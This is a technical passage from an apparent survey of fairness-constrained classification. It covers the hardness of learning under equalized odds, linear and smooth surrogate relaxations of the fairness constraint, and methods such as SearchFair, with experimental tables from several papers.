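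Let L* be the hinge loss of the best linear score whose decisions satisfy equalized odds exactly. The learner must find a rule with hinge loss at most L* plus a small excess, and disparity at most ε. The rule may be randomised and need not be linear. Woodworth and colleagues proved that, if random K-XOR is as hard as Daniely assumed, no polynomial-time learner can do this for every distribution when the excess and ε are both below 1/8. Their theorem statement refers to exponential time, but the proof only rules out polynomial time.

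The proof is a reduction. It shows how anyone with an efficient fair learner could use it to solve Daniely's halfspace problem:

1. Copy the hard halfspace data into a small group that makes up 1/16 of a new population.
2. Fill the other 15/16 with a large group that contains only two types of people. Choose their labels so that accepting everyone of the first type and refusing everyone of the second gives the same true and false positive rates as the best halfspace has on the hard data.
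3. Run the fair learner on the combined population.
4. Use its predictions for the small group as predictions for the original data.

The rates in step 2 are unknown at the start, but trying a grid of possible values is enough, and the size of the grid doesn't depend on the number of features.

The method works because the combined population has a linear score that is exactly fair and has low loss. This score separates the two types in the large group and applies the best halfspace in the small one. The fair learner must come close to that loss, and since the large group dominates the average, the learner must predict that group well, which is easy. Equalized odds then forces the learner to have nearly the same true and false positive rates in the small group, where good prediction is assumed to be impossible.

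Suppose the best halfspace is wrong on 5% of the hard data, and take the excess and ε at their limit of 1/8. The proof makes a small adjustment to the learner's output and bounds its error on the combined population at 29.7%. Of this, 4.7 points come from the halfspace's mistakes in the large group, 12.5 from an allowance for the small group and 12.5 from the permitted excess loss. The tolerance on disparity adds at most 11.7 points when the result is carried over to the small group, so the predictions for the hard data are wrong at most 41.4% of the time. That is a poor classifier, but it clearly beats guessing, which no efficient learner can guarantee under the K-XOR assumption.

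So the constraint can make an easy problem hard, because it brings back the counting of decisions that the hinge loss had removed from the objective. Tiegel doesn't discuss fairness, but the reduction uses only the conclusion about halfspaces, so it should also work under the lattice assumption.

*Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning* (2018) reports a similar effect for a different notion of fairness, which requires a classifier to treat people similarly if a given metric rates them as similar. The paper attributes the hardness of perfectly fair learning, even for improper learners, to the fairness constraint alone, but describes the metrics in its proof as arguably contrived.

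The same reservation applies to Woodworth and colleagues' theorem, which concerns the worst case. Its population is built to make the small group almost unpredictable for any efficient learner, and real loan records may be much easier to learn from. The theorem also does not cover tolerances of 1/8 or more. It rules out an efficient method with a guarantee for every distribution, so a practical method has to relax the constraint, assume something about the data, or do without a guarantee.

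### Mixing classifiers instead of averaging thresholds

The non-convexity itself has a remedy that needs no surrogate. Instead of choosing one classifier, the learner chooses a distribution Q over the classifiers in H. For each applicant, the lender draws a classifier h from Q and follows its decision. Write G(h) for the signed gap between the groups' acceptance rates under h. The randomised classifier's acceptance rate in each group is the average of the individual classifiers' rates, weighted by Q, so its gap is

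G(Q) = Σ Q(h) G(h)

G(Q) is linear in the weights Q(h), however irregularly G(h) varies from one classifier to the next. The constraints G(Q) ≤ ε and −G(Q) ≤ ε are therefore linear and define a convex set. The equal opportunity and equalized odds constraints are also linear in the weights, as is the error rate.

In the four-person example, thresholds of 1.5 and 3.5 both have a disparity of 50 points, but in opposite directions. An even mixture of the two always accepts the person in group A with a score of 4 and never accepts the one with a score of 1. It accepts each member of group B half the time. Both groups then have a 50% acceptance rate, so the disparity is zero. Mixing the fair thresholds 0.5 and 2.5 also gives a fair result, with 75% accepted in each group, whereas averaging them gave the unfair threshold of 1.5.

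The equality holds only on average over the draws. If the lender drew one threshold and used it for all four people, the disparity would be 50 points every time. Even with a separate draw for each applicant, two people with identical records can get different decisions.

The problem is convex in Q but can still be very large, because Q has a weight for every classifier in H, and H could contain more than 10⁴¹ classifiers. Agarwal and colleagues' reduction avoids listing them by repeatedly solving a cost-sensitive classification problem, in which each example has its own penalty for each possible prediction. For halfspaces, that problem includes minimising the 0-1 loss as a special case, so it is still hard in the worst case. This is consistent with Woodworth and colleagues' theorem, which allows randomised classifiers.

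## Linear relaxations of the constraint

Linear relaxations require less computation than mixing classifiers. They use a single classifier and constrain the groups' average scores instead of their acceptance rates. Such constraints exist for demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds.

### The covariance constraint

Zafar, Gomez Rodriguez and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Fair Classifiers*, proposed a constraint of this kind for demographic parity. Let A be 1 for members of one group and 0 for members of the other, and let p be the share of training examples with A = 1. Then

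(1/n) Σ (Aᵢ − p) h(Xᵢ) = p(1 − p) × (approval rate in group 1 − approval rate in group 0)

The left side is the covariance between group and decision. In the loan table, if the smaller group is group 1, then p = 0.2. The rule that approves only high scores approves 70 members of the smaller group, who contribute 0.8 each, and 510 members of the larger group, who contribute −0.2 each. The sum is −46. Dividing by 1,000 and then by p(1 − p) = 0.16 gives the demographic parity gap, −28.75 points.

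So far, nothing is approximate. The relaxation replaces the decision h(Xᵢ), which is 0 or 1, with the score f(Xᵢ):

−c ≤ (1/n) Σ (Aᵢ − p) f(Xᵢ) ≤ c

By the same algebra, the middle term is p(1 − p) times the gap between the groups' average scores. If the score is linear, both inequalities are linear in the weights. The learner can add them to logistic regression or to a support vector machine (SVM), which minimises the hinge loss plus a penalty on large weights. The learner can also add another pair for each additional protected attribute.

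Halving all the weights and the intercept halves the covariance but changes no decision, so the limit c does not set how much disparity is allowed. The lender has to find a suitable c by trial.

In *Fairness Constraints*, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2019) reported how much accuracy a classifier loses under the constraint on two artificial datasets of 4,000 examples each. The datasets differ only in how closely the group correlates with the label.

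| Correlation of group and label | Constraint | Error | Approved in group 0 | Approved in group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | None | 13% | 33% | 74% |
| Weaker | Loose | 18% | 44% | 62% |
| Weaker | Tight | 26% | 50% | 51% |
| Stronger | None | 13% | 21% | 87% |
| Stronger | Loose | 29% | 38% | 62% |
| Stronger | Tight | 40% | 47% | 46% |

The constraint nearly equalised the approval rates in both cases. With the stronger correlation, however, the classifier was not much better than guessing, which would be right about half the time because half of the labels are positive.

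The 2015 experiments used two real datasets. Adult contains 45,222 people from the 1994 American census, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000. Bank contains 41,188 bank clients, and the task is to predict who will open a savings deposit. As Zafar and colleagues lowered c, the ratio between the groups' acceptance rates rose, reaching 100% on the training data when the covariance was zero. A pre-processing method they tried for comparison never raised the ratio above 80%.

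On Adult, the constrained classifier reached parity by moving men to the negative class and women to the positive class. On Bank, the groups were clients aged 25 to 60 and everyone younger or older. The second group had opened deposits much more often (34% against 10%), and the classifier reached parity by rejecting more of its members. A bank looking for customers would not want that, so Zafar and colleagues also proposed the reverse problem, in which the learner minimises the covariance while keeping the training loss within a factor 1 + γ of its unconstrained minimum. A stricter version limits each person's loss separately, so that no previously accepted person in a chosen set is rejected. This version gave lower accuracy for the same degree of parity.

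The 2019 paper calls the covariance a proxy, because zero covariance does not imply equal acceptance rates. It also states that equal acceptance rates imply a covariance near zero in a large sample, which is not true in general. Suppose half of group A scores 10 and half scores −1, while half of group B scores 1 and half scores −1. Both groups have an acceptance rate of 50%, but their average scores are 4.5 and 0, so the covariance is not zero. The constraint can therefore exclude fair classifiers as well as allow unfair ones.

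### A linear loss for equal opportunity

Donini and colleagues reached a similar constraint for equal opportunity by changing the loss function. Among people who repaid, the 0-1 loss counts refusals, so the gap between the groups' average losses is the gap between their true positive rates. Donini and colleagues replaced the 0-1 loss in the constraint with the linear loss (1 − m)/2, where m is the margin. The two losses agree when the margin is exactly 1 or −1. For someone who repaid, the margin is the score itself, so the constraint becomes

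½ |average score of group 1's repaid members − average score of group 2's repaid members| ≤ ε̂

The objective keeps the hinge loss, which is never below the 0-1 loss, so a low value guarantees few errors on the training data.

The method also handles curved boundaries by means of a kernel, a function κ(x, x′) that measures how similar two applicants are. Each kernel corresponds to a mapping φ into a space with more features, often infinitely many, in which κ(x, x′) is the inner product of φ(x) and φ(x′). The score f(x) = ⟨w, φ(x)⟩ is linear in the new features. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the averages of φ(x) over the repaid members of each group, and let u = μ₁ − μ₂. If ε absorbs the factor of ½, the constraint is

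|⟨w, u⟩| ≤ ε

The weight vector w must be orthogonal to u, the difference of the group means, when ε = 0, and nearly orthogonal when ε is small.

The learner never has to compute φ. The best score has the form f(x) = Σ βᵢ κ(xᵢ, x), with one coefficient for each training example, and ⟨w, u⟩ is a linear function of those coefficients. It is the sum of each βᵢ times the difference between example i's average similarity to the repaid members of group 1 and its average similarity to those of group 2. With ε = 0, an ordinary SVM gives the same classifier if it uses the kernel

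κ(x, t) − ⟨φ(x), u⟩⟨φ(t), u⟩ / ‖u‖²

which removes each applicant's component in the direction of u.

For a linear model with ε = 0, the lender can build the constraint into the data instead. It picks the feature i for which |uᵢ| is largest, deletes it, and replaces every other feature j with

x̃ⱼ = xⱼ − xᵢ uⱼ/uᵢ

This comes from solving ⟨w, u⟩ = 0 for wᵢ. (The paper prints the ratio upside down.) Suppose the members of one group who repaid have an average income of 50 (in thousands) and 8 years at their address, and those of the other group have 40 and 6. Then u = (10, 2), and the new feature is years minus 0.2 × income. Its average is −2 in both groups, so every linear score that uses it satisfies the constraint. The lender can then run any linear learner on the new data. With more than two groups, each group after the first adds one such constraint.

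Because u is a difference of averages, a single wrong record can change it greatly. Suppose the second group has 100 repaid loans and a clerk enters one income of 40 as 1,040. The group's average income rises to 50, so u becomes (0, 2). The constraint now forbids any use of years at the address and does not restrict the use of income.

### Donini and colleagues' experiments

In 2018, Donini and colleagues tested the method with ε = 0 on five datasets: Arrhythmia (detecting an abnormal heart rhythm), COMPAS (predicting reoffending), Adult (predicting income), German (judging credit risk) and Drug (predicting heroin use). They left out datasets on which an SVM already had a disparity below about 10 points. The table gives the test error and the equal opportunity disparity of linear models that could use the group as a feature.

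| Dataset | Ordinary SVM | Post-processing | Error-rate constraint | Linear-loss constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 21%, 14 points | 26%, 7 points | 29%, 3 points | 21%, 4 points |
| COMPAS | 24%, 17 points | 33%, 21 points | 31%, 10 points | 24%, 4 points |
| Adult | 19%, 14 points | 20%, 10 points | 22%, 5 points | 23%, 1 point |
| German | 29%, 17 points | 39%, 15 points | 38%, 13 points | 31%, 5 points |
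| Drug | 19%, 44 points | 23%, 22 points | 31%, 2 points | 21%, 5 points |

The post-processing method is Hardt and colleagues' correction. The error-rate constraint is by Zafar and colleagues, but is separate from their covariance constraint. It had slightly lower disparity than the linear-loss constraint on Arrhythmia and Drug, but its error was 8 to 10 percentage points higher. The linear-loss constraint had the lowest disparity on the other three datasets, and it increased error most on Adult, from 19% to 23%.

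Post-processing did much worse here than in Cruz and Hardt's larger comparison, probably in part because an SVM's scores need not be close to true probabilities.

Part of the reduction in disparity came from how Donini and colleagues chose the training settings. Among those that reached at least 90% of the best accuracy, they took the one with the lowest disparity. But the same procedure reduced an ordinary SVM's disparity by only 1 to 6 points, so at least half of the improvement on every dataset came from the constraint. The preprocessing step also worked with the lasso, a linear method that sets many weights to zero. On Arrhythmia, it reduced the lasso's disparity from 11 points to 3 and raised its error from 21% to 23%.

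### The second-moment relaxation of equalized odds

Woodworth and colleagues relaxed equalized odds after proving that the exact version is intractable even with the hinge loss. Their condition, equalized correlations, involves only variances and covariances, which statisticians call second moments. For a real-valued score R, it is

cov(R, A) × var(Y) = cov(R, Y) × cov(Y, A)

The score may be correlated with the group only to the extent that both are correlated with repayment. With two groups and a yes-or-no label, this means that the gap in average score between the groups among people who repaid and the gap among people who defaulted must have a weighted sum of zero. In the loan table, the weights are in the ratio 10 to 9, so an advantage of 0.9 for one group among those who repaid could cancel a disadvantage of 1 for the same group among those who defaulted, which equalized odds does not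 allow.

If X, A and Y are jointly Gaussian and the learner minimises the squared loss, the best predictor under equalized odds is linear. In this setting, a linear predictor satisfies equalized odds exactly when it satisfies equalized correlations. A binary label is never Gaussian, so this result motivates the relaxation for classification but doesn't justify it.

For linear scores, equalized correlations is a single linear equation in the weights, so a learner can efficiently minimise any convex loss under it. With the squared loss, it can even train without the constraint and correct the score afterwards. If all variables have mean zero, the best constrained score is

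R* = R̂ − k (A − R̂ cov(Y, A)/var(Y))

where R̂ is the best unconstrained linear score and k depends only on the variances and covariances of R̂, A and Y.

Woodworth and colleagues' earlier counterexample to post-processing illustrates this. In it, the group A predicts repayment slightly better than the feature X does. With every variable coded as 1 or −1 and q = 0.01, the unconstrained score is about 0.33X + 0.67A. Its sign always equals A, so its decisions depend only on the group. The correction has k ≈ 1.94, which cancels the group term and leaves 0.96X. The resulting classifier approves everyone with X = 1, which is the fair solution.

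That solution happens to satisfy equalized odds exactly. Outside the Gaussian case, Woodworth and colleagues' theorems do not bound the equalized odds disparity of the final decisions.

### When the relaxed disparity bounds the true one

Donini and colleagues gave a condition under which their relaxed constraint does limit the true disparity. Write sign f(X) for the decision, coded as 1 or −1. The true equal opportunity disparity is half the gap between the groups' average signs among people who repaid, and the relaxed disparity is half the gap between their average scores. Define

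Δ̂ = ½ × the sum over both groups of |average of sign f(X) − f(X) among repaid members|

Then, on the same data,

true disparity ≤ relaxed disparity + Δ̂

The bound is useful when the average score in each group is close to the average sign of the scores. Donini and colleagues measured Δ̂ between 0.03 and 0.06 on the five datasets, so a relaxed disparity of zero on the data used for that measurement would mean a true disparity of at most 3 to 6 percentage points.

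Lohaus and colleagues object that this guarantee comes too late. Δ̂ is not a convex function of the weights, so Donini and colleagues do not limit it during training and check it only once they have a classifier. At that point they can compute the true disparity directly, so they no longer need a bound. The bound would be useful before training if every classifier in H had a small Δ̂, but Lohaus and colleagues do not know whether such a class exists.

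They are right that the bound doesn't work as a guarantee, but the measured values still help explain why the constraint worked well on those five datasets.

### How an unfair classifier can satisfy the constraint

Lohaus and colleagues found two ways a linear relaxation can fail. The first concerns the intercept, the constant b in a score f(x) = g(x) + b. Changing b shifts every score equally, so the gap between the groups' average scores stays the same, but the acceptance rates can change completely. This is why a linear constraint allows every threshold in the four-person example. Training therefore sets the intercept only to reduce the loss, regardless of the effect on the disparity.

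The second failure affects flexible models, which can change a few scores without changing much else. Suppose each group has 100 members and every score is 1 or −1. The classifier accepts 60 people in the first group and 40 in the second, so the average scores are 0.2 and −0.2. If the learner raises the score of one accepted person in the second group from 1 to 41, both averages are 0.2. The relaxed disparity is zero, but no decision has changed and the true disparity is still 20 points. If that person repaid, the change doesn't increase the hinge loss, which is zero for any margin of 1 or more.

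Lohaus and colleagues observed this on the Adult dataset with a radial basis function kernel, which measures similarity by distance and allows very irregular boundaries. They trained classifiers on 1,000 people with many combinations of tolerance and regularisation, the penalty that keeps a model simple. Tightening the tolerance had no effect on the test disparity when regularisation was weak, but reduced it when regularisation was stronger.

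They then compared linear and RBF kernels on six datasets, setting the tolerance to zero and choosing the other settings for accuracy alone. The demographic parity disparity and error on test data appear below for four of the datasets. The task in Dutch is to predict income level from census records, in CelebA to predict from a photograph's other listed attributes whether a celebrity is smiling, and in Communities to predict which American communities have a lot of violent crime.

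| Dataset | Kernel | No constraint | Covariance constraint | Relaxed disparity under the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Linear | 25 points, 19% | 0 points, 24% | 0.00 |
| Adult | rbf | 21 points, 18% | 20 points, 18% | 0.02 |
| Dutch | Linear | 17 points, 19% | 3 points, 23% | 0.03 |
| Dutch | rbf | 16 points, 19% | 13 points, 20% | 0.07 |
| CelebA | Linear | 25 points, 16% | 21 points, 16% | 0.02 |
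| CelebA | rbf | 20 points, 15% | 17 points, 15% | 0.02 |
| Communities | Linear | 65 points, 16% | 15 points, 27% | 0.09 |
| Communities | rbf | 67 points, 14% | 45 points, 20% | 0.22 |

The constraint failed most clearly on Adult with the rbf kernel, where it reduced the relaxed disparity from 0.52 to 0.02 but the true disparity by only 1 point. The linear kernel did much better on Adult, Dutch and Communities. But on Adult, the true disparity fell to zero because the classifier predicted a low income for almost everyone, which is also how SearchFair, Lohaus and colleagues' own method, reached parity there. A linear kernel is not enough by itself, as the results on CelebA show. The constraint of Donini and colleagues gave similar results throughout.

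Some of the failures with flexible models are ordinary overfitting. On COMPAS with the rbf kernel, a model trained under the covariance constraint with zero tolerance had a relaxed disparity of 0.24 on the test data, so even the relaxed constraint held only on the training data.

These results also make Donini and colleagues' figures look less reliable. They reported an equal opportunity disparity of 1 point for their linear method on Adult. Lohaus and colleagues measured 11 points with the same constraint and a linear kernel, using a version of the dataset with nine features. The different selection procedure does not fully explain the gap, because linear relaxations still failed on equal opportunity for Adult when Lohaus and colleagues used Donini and colleagues' procedure.

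### When linear relaxations still serve

A linear relaxation works best with a simple, well-regularised model whose scores have a similar distribution in each group. If the two distributions differ only by a shift, equal averages make them identical, so the acceptance rates match at every cut-off. If one group has a few extreme scores or a much wider spread, equal averages no longer ensure equal acceptance rates. The lender can look for both problems by plotting each group's scores, and should measure the true disparity on fresh data in any case.

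Selecting the settings for fairness as well as accuracy also helps. When Lohaus and colleagues used Donini and colleagues' selection procedure, most of the failures with the rbf kernel disappeared, but the linear kernel still failed on CelebA. They dislike the procedure because they can't tell whether the fairness comes from the constraint or from the choice of settings. That is a good reason not to credit the relaxation with the result, but it matters less to a lender that only needs one fair classifier and can check its disparity on data not used in the selection.

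None of this guarantees before training that the true disparity will be small. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (2025) gives up convexity to get such a guarantee. It replaces each decision with a bounded smooth function, so one score of 41 can no longer offset twenty refusals, and it proves that the true disparity is small whenever the surrogate's value is small.

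## Tighter surrogates for the fairness constraint

A linear relaxation fails when a few extreme scores offset many ordinary decisions. A surrogate that follows the decisions more closely must be nonlinear, and bounding a nonlinear function both above and below usually makes the problem non-convex. Each method below loses either the guarantee of a global optimum, the guarantee of fairness or some accuracy.

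### Counting only the mistakes

Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, wanted to equalise error rates between groups. They kept their covariance constraint but replaced each person's score with

g = min(0, m)

where m is the margin. A correct decision contributes nothing, and a wrong one contributes its distance from the boundary with a minus sign. To equalise true positive rates, the learner sets g to zero for everyone who defaulted. To equalise false positive rates, it does the same for everyone who repaid.

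With a linear score, g is a concave function of the weights, so subtracting one group's values from the other's leaves a constraint with a convex part and a concave part. Zafar and colleagues used a convex-concave solver, which replaces the part that makes the constraint non-convex with a linear approximation at the current solution, solves the resulting convex problem and repeats. The method is fast, but it can stop at a local optimum, and nothing indicates how far that is from the best solution.

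The surrogate is still sensitive to extreme scores. Lohaus and colleagues write the demographic parity version with min(0, f(X)), which is zero for everyone the classifier accepts. In the earlier example, where every score is 1 or −1 and the classifier accepts 60 of 100 people in the first group and 40 of 100 in the second, the averages of min(0, f(X)) are −0.4 and −0.6. If the learner lowers the score of one refused person in the first group from −1 to −21, that group's average also becomes −0.6. The relaxed disparity is then zero, but the true disparity is still 20 percentage points.

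Zafar and colleagues tested the constraint on artificial datasets of 10,000 examples. In one, ordinary logistic regression was 78% accurate but accepted one group more readily. That group had a false positive rate of 30%, against 14% for the other group, and a false negative rate of 12%, against 31%. Constraining either rate nearly removed both gaps. In another dataset, one group was harder to classify and had higher rates of both false positives (33% against 8%) and false negatives (26% against 12%). Constraining one rate could then widen the gap in the other, and constraining both greatly reduced accuracy. Across the datasets, classifiers that did not use group membership to make decisions were about 5 percentage points less accurate than those that did.

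### A separate bound for each direction

Wu, Zhang and Wu (2019), in *On Convexity and Bounds of Fairness-aware Classification*, avoided the convex-concave problem by using a different function for each side of the limit. They start from the form of the gap that adds the acceptance rate in group A to the refusal rate in group B and subtracts 1. A convex function that is never below the yes-or-no decision gives an upper bound U on the gap, and a concave function that is never above it gives a lower bound L. With hinge functions, these are

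U(f) = average in A of max(0, 1 + f) + average in B of max(0, 1 − f) − 1

L(f) = average in A of min(1, f) + average in B of min(1, −f) − 1

The learner imposes U ≤ c₁ and L ≥ −c₂. With linear scores, both conditions are convex, so standard software finds the global optimum if any classifier satisfies them.

Often no classifier satisfies both conditions, because the bounds are too far apart. If everyone has a score of 0, the disparity is zero, but U = 1 and L = −1. U − L is at least 2 for every classifier, because max(0, 1 + f) + max(0, 1 − f) is at least 2 for every score f. The two conditions therefore cannot both hold unless c₁ + c₂ is at least 2.

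Wu and colleagues proved a theorem that allows somewhat looser thresholds. Let M be the largest disparity any classifier could have on the data, which is reached by accepting exactly those people whose features make them more likely than average to belong to group A. For the hinge functions, the theorem guarantees a disparity of at most ε if c₁ = c₂ = ε + 1 − M. But these thresholds add up to at least 2 only when ε is at least M, and then every classifier is already within the tolerance, so the guarantee is useless for this pair of functions. They measured M at 97 points on the Adult income data and 52 points on Dutch, so no useful tolerance would have been feasible.

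Lohaus and colleagues found the same problem by experiment. On an artificial dataset with linear boundaries, the constraints had no solution when both tolerances were 1.13 or less, although a disparity cannot exceed 1. When one tolerance was 0, the constraints had no solution for values of the other up to 1.95.

M is still useful as a preliminary check, since a lender needs no constraint if M is below ε on its data. Wu and colleagues made a version of Adult with binary features and shuffled values for sex. M was 4.6 points on this version, and four ordinary classifiers trained on it had disparities of at most 0.1 points, compared with 32 to 45 points on the original data.

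In their main experiments, Wu and colleagues adjusted c₁ and c₂ directly instead of using the thresholds from the theorem. On Adult and Dutch, their method reached much smaller disparities than either constraint from Zafar and colleagues. So the paired bounds can work well as a heuristic, but the lender has to check the disparity afterwards, as with a linear relaxation.

### SearchFair

Lohaus and colleagues' own method, SearchFair, uses one of these bounds as a penalty and measures the true disparity separately. It minimises

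surrogate loss + λ × U(f) + β × (squared size of the weights)

U stands for the signed gap, without an absolute value, so the whole objective is convex. Increasing the multiplier λ moves the classifier from favouring group A towards favouring group B. The algorithm looks for the point in between where it favours neither:

1. Train with λ = 0 and measure the true gap. If it favours group A, use U as the penalty. If it favours group B, use −L, which is also convex.
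2. Train with λ = 1 and check that the gap now has the opposite sign. If not, try other values of λ or another penalty.
3. Train with λ halfway between the two values, and keep the half of the range whose ends still have opposite signs. Repeat this step.
4. Return the classifier at whichever end has the smaller disparity.

Lohaus and colleagues repeated step 3 ten times, which narrows the range of λ to about a thousandth of its original width. U's looseness does much less harm here than in a constraint, because U only has to move the classifier in the right direction.

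The search depends on a theorem that the population gap changes continuously with λ. A continuous quantity that is positive at one end and negative at the other must be zero somewhere between them. The theorem assumes that:

- the objective is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere, which the penalty on the weights ensures;
- the fairness penalty stays within fixed limits;
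- there is a distance between classifiers, and a small change in the classifier makes only a small change in each person's score;
- almost nobody in either group has a score of exactly zero;
- the features have a probability density in each group.

Strong convexity gives each λ a single best classifier. If λ changes by a small amount t, that classifier moves by at most a constant times √t. Few people's predictions then change, so the gap changes only slightly.

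On a finite sample, the training disparity still changes in jumps, and people with identical features cross the decision boundary together. SearchFair can therefore only bring the disparity close to zero.

More seriously, the theorem does not guarantee accuracy. A classifier that refuses everyone has no disparity, and the search may end near it. Lohaus and colleagues proved separately that a fair and accurate classifier exists if, under some measure of similarity, people with the same label resemble each other more than people with different labels, by a margin that does not depend on the group. They did not prove that SearchFair finds that classifier.

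### What SearchFair achieved on six datasets

In 2020, Lohaus and colleagues compared SearchFair with five baselines: no constraint, the two linear relaxations, a non-convex method by Cotter and colleagues, and a classifier that always predicts the more common label. The table gives the demographic parity disparity and the error on test data for the two methods that came closest to parity.

| Dataset | SearchFair, linear | SearchFair, rbf | Non-convex method, linear | Non-convex method, rbf | Constant classifier's error |
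|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0 points, 24% | 1 point, 24% | 0 points, 24% | 2 points, 24% | 24% |
| Dutch | 2 points, 23% | 2 points, 23% | 4 points, 25% | 1 point, 25% | 48% |
| CelebA | 2 points, 19% | 1 point, 17% | 5 points, 18% | 1 point, 18% | 48% |
| COMPAS | 3 points, 45% | 7 points, 40% | 6 points, 46% | 4 points, 40% | 46% |
| Communities | 1 point, 33% | 2 points, 32% | 2 points, 32% | 3 points, 32% | 34% |
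| German | 4 points, 26% | 5 points, 25% | 3 points, 27% | 6 points, 25% | 29% |

On Dutch and CelebA, SearchFair nearly eliminated the disparity and stayed far more accurate than the constant classifier. On German, the unconstrained classifiers had a disparity of only 5 points, so there was little to improve.

Like the near-constant classifiers on Adult, the results on Communities and on COMPAS with the linear kernel are disappointing, because their errors are close to the constant classifier's. Without a constraint, the error was about 15% on Communities and 34% on COMPAS. In these cases, the method achieved parity mainly by losing predictive accuracy.

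Enforcing equal opportunity reduced accuracy less on Adult. With the rbf kernel, SearchFair cut that disparity from 24 points to 5 and raised the error only from 18% to 20%. But on Communities, which had 1,500 training examples, the disparity on test data was still 30 points with the same kernel. This contradicts Lohaus and colleagues' statement that SearchFair always comes very close to zero. The most likely cause is overfitting, because the search equalises rates on the training data.

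### A smooth step

The other approach gives up convexity and replaces each decision with a bounded function that resembles a step. Padh, Antognini and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm*, used

tanh(c × max(0, f))

with c = 3. It is 0 for everyone the classifier refuses and approaches 1 as the score rises. A score of 0.1 counts as 0.29 of an acceptance, a score of 1 as 0.995, and a score of 41 as 1. An extreme score therefore has almost no more influence than an ordinary acceptance.

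A larger c brings the function closer to a true step, and Padh and colleagues proved that the two coincide in the limit. But a larger c also makes the gradient less useful. For refused applicants, the gradient is always zero, so the fairness term does not indicate which of them the classifier should start to accept.

Padh and colleagues trained a small neural network to reduce the prediction loss and the surrogate disparity together. They added a tenth of the prediction loss to the fairness objective, because a constant classifier would minimise the surrogate disparity alone. On Adult, COMPAS, Dutch and CelebA, their network lost less accuracy than the fair baselines while greatly reducing disparity. Some baselines were fairer on Adult and COMPAS, but their predictions were nearly constant.

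Padh and colleagues took the baseline results from Lohaus and colleagues, who had used linear and kernel models, so part of the advantage may come from the network rather than the surrogate.

### When a fairness penalty overwhelms the loss

A penalty can also fail by growing without limit. *Scalable and Stable Surrogates for Flexible Classifiers with Fairness Constraints* (Bendekgey and Sudderth, 2021) analysed this failure for learners that minimise the logistic loss plus λ times a surrogate for the signed gap.

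Suppose the surrogate is the gap in average scores, a yes-or-no feature applies to 5% of the favoured group and 1% of the other, and 1% of all examples have both the feature and a positive label. Lowering the feature's weight by one unit reduces the gap by 0.04. It increases the average loss by at most 0.01, because the loss rises only on examples with both the feature and a positive label. If λ is above 0.01/0.04 = 0.25, every further reduction in the weight lowers the objective, so the weight tends to minus infinity and the objective has no minimum.

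In general, for a feature that is never negative and has a higher average in the favoured group, the critical value under the linear surrogate is

λ* = (average over all examples of feature × label) / (average in favoured group − average in other group)

with labels coded as 1 and 0. On Adult, a job category covering 4% of the people gave λ* ≈ 0.066. Above that value, the average logistic loss became far worse, although accuracy hardly showed it because so few people had the feature. Neural networks are more vulnerable because they learn their own features, and training can create one that makes λ* very small.

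A single extreme record can do similar damage. On an artificial dataset, Bendekgey and Sudderth added one person from the less favoured group with both features equal to 1,000 and a correct positive label. With the linear surrogate and a disparity limit of 3 points, accuracy fell from 74% to 53%. An unconstrained classifier did not change, since it already classified that person correctly.

They proposed three alternatives. The first, the log-sigmoid difference, replaces each decision with log(1 + e^f) and subtracts one group's average from the other's. For false positive rates, the averages cover only people who defaulted, and log(1 + e^f) is their logistic loss, so the penalty only reweights the examples. In the loan table, defaulters in the larger group make up 30% of all examples and those in the smaller group 10%. With λ = 0.05, each defaulter in the larger group has weight 1 + 0.05/0.3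 = 1.17 and each in the smaller group has weight 1 − 0.05/0.1 = 0.5. Logistic regression stays convex as long as no weight is negative, which here means λ ≤ 0.1. A small value of this surrogate does not guarantee a small true disparity.

The log-sigmoid sum is an upper bound like U, with log(1 + e^f)/log 2 in place of the hinge function. It cannot fall below −1, so it cannot overwhelm the loss, and the added outlier did not affect it. Like U, it is at least 1 when everyone has the same score, so imposing it as a strict limit could exclude perfectly fair classifiers. Bendekgey and Sudderth instead increase λ until the measured disparity is within the tolerance.

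The third surrogate is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−f)), which is also bounded, between 0 and 1. However, it is non-convex even for a linear score, and its gradient is almost zero at extreme scores.

The 2021 experiments included a residual network for photographs and the language model BERT for restaurant and business reviews, both long superseded. On CelebA photographs, the linear surrogate broke down almost immediately, and its average log-likelihood was a thousand times worse than that of the alternatives. Networks that started from pre-trained weights were less affected. The log-sigmoid difference performed best overall, although it had the weakest guarantee. The sum gave less accurate probabilities, possibly because it penalises confident scores, and the sigmoid was slightly less accurate on the larger datasets.

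The analysis also shows that SearchFair's guarantee does not cover two cases. With some surrogates, no value of λ reverses the sign of the fairness gap, so the search cannot bring it to zero. With neural networks, whose loss is non-convex, the gap may not change continuously with λ. SearchFair can handle images through a kernel, but on a dataset of faces it was much less accurate than a deep network with a fairness penalty.

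### Constraining a smooth surrogate directly

*Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* replaces the penalty with a strict limit, so the lender can set a tolerance instead of searching for λ. Its surrogate starts as a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 as the score goes from −½ to ½:

min(1, max(0, f + ½))

The two corners are then rounded by replacing each max(u, 0) with ½(u + √(u² + μ)), where a smaller μ gives sharper corners.

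Suppose every person's surrogate value is within γ of 0 or 1, on the correct side, and the surrogate disparity is at most ε. The paper states that the true disparity is then at most ε + γ. That is slightly too small. If everyone in one group has a value of 0.9 and everyone in the other has 0.1, then γ = 0.1 and the surrogate disparity is 0.8, but the true disparity is 1. The correct bound is

(ε + γ) / (1 − γ)

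For ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.02, this is 7.1 points instead of 7, so the correction hardly matters when γ is small.

Multiplying the scores by a constant before applying the surrogate makes γ smaller. Without this scaling, classifiers trained with the sigmoid were far from the required fairness level, while those trained with the rounded ramp came close. With scores multiplied by 50, both kinds of classifier nearly met it.

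The experiments used a neural network on Adult and a linear model on law student records. One group's acceptance rate had to be at least a given fraction of the other's. The training algorithm repeatedly solves a quadratic problem in which linear approximations replace the constraints. The paper reports similar results on training and test data. Accuracy on the training data was as follows:

| Dataset | Ratio of at least 0.8 | Ratio of at least 0.9 | Constant classifier |
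|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 81.4% | 80.8% | 75.6% |
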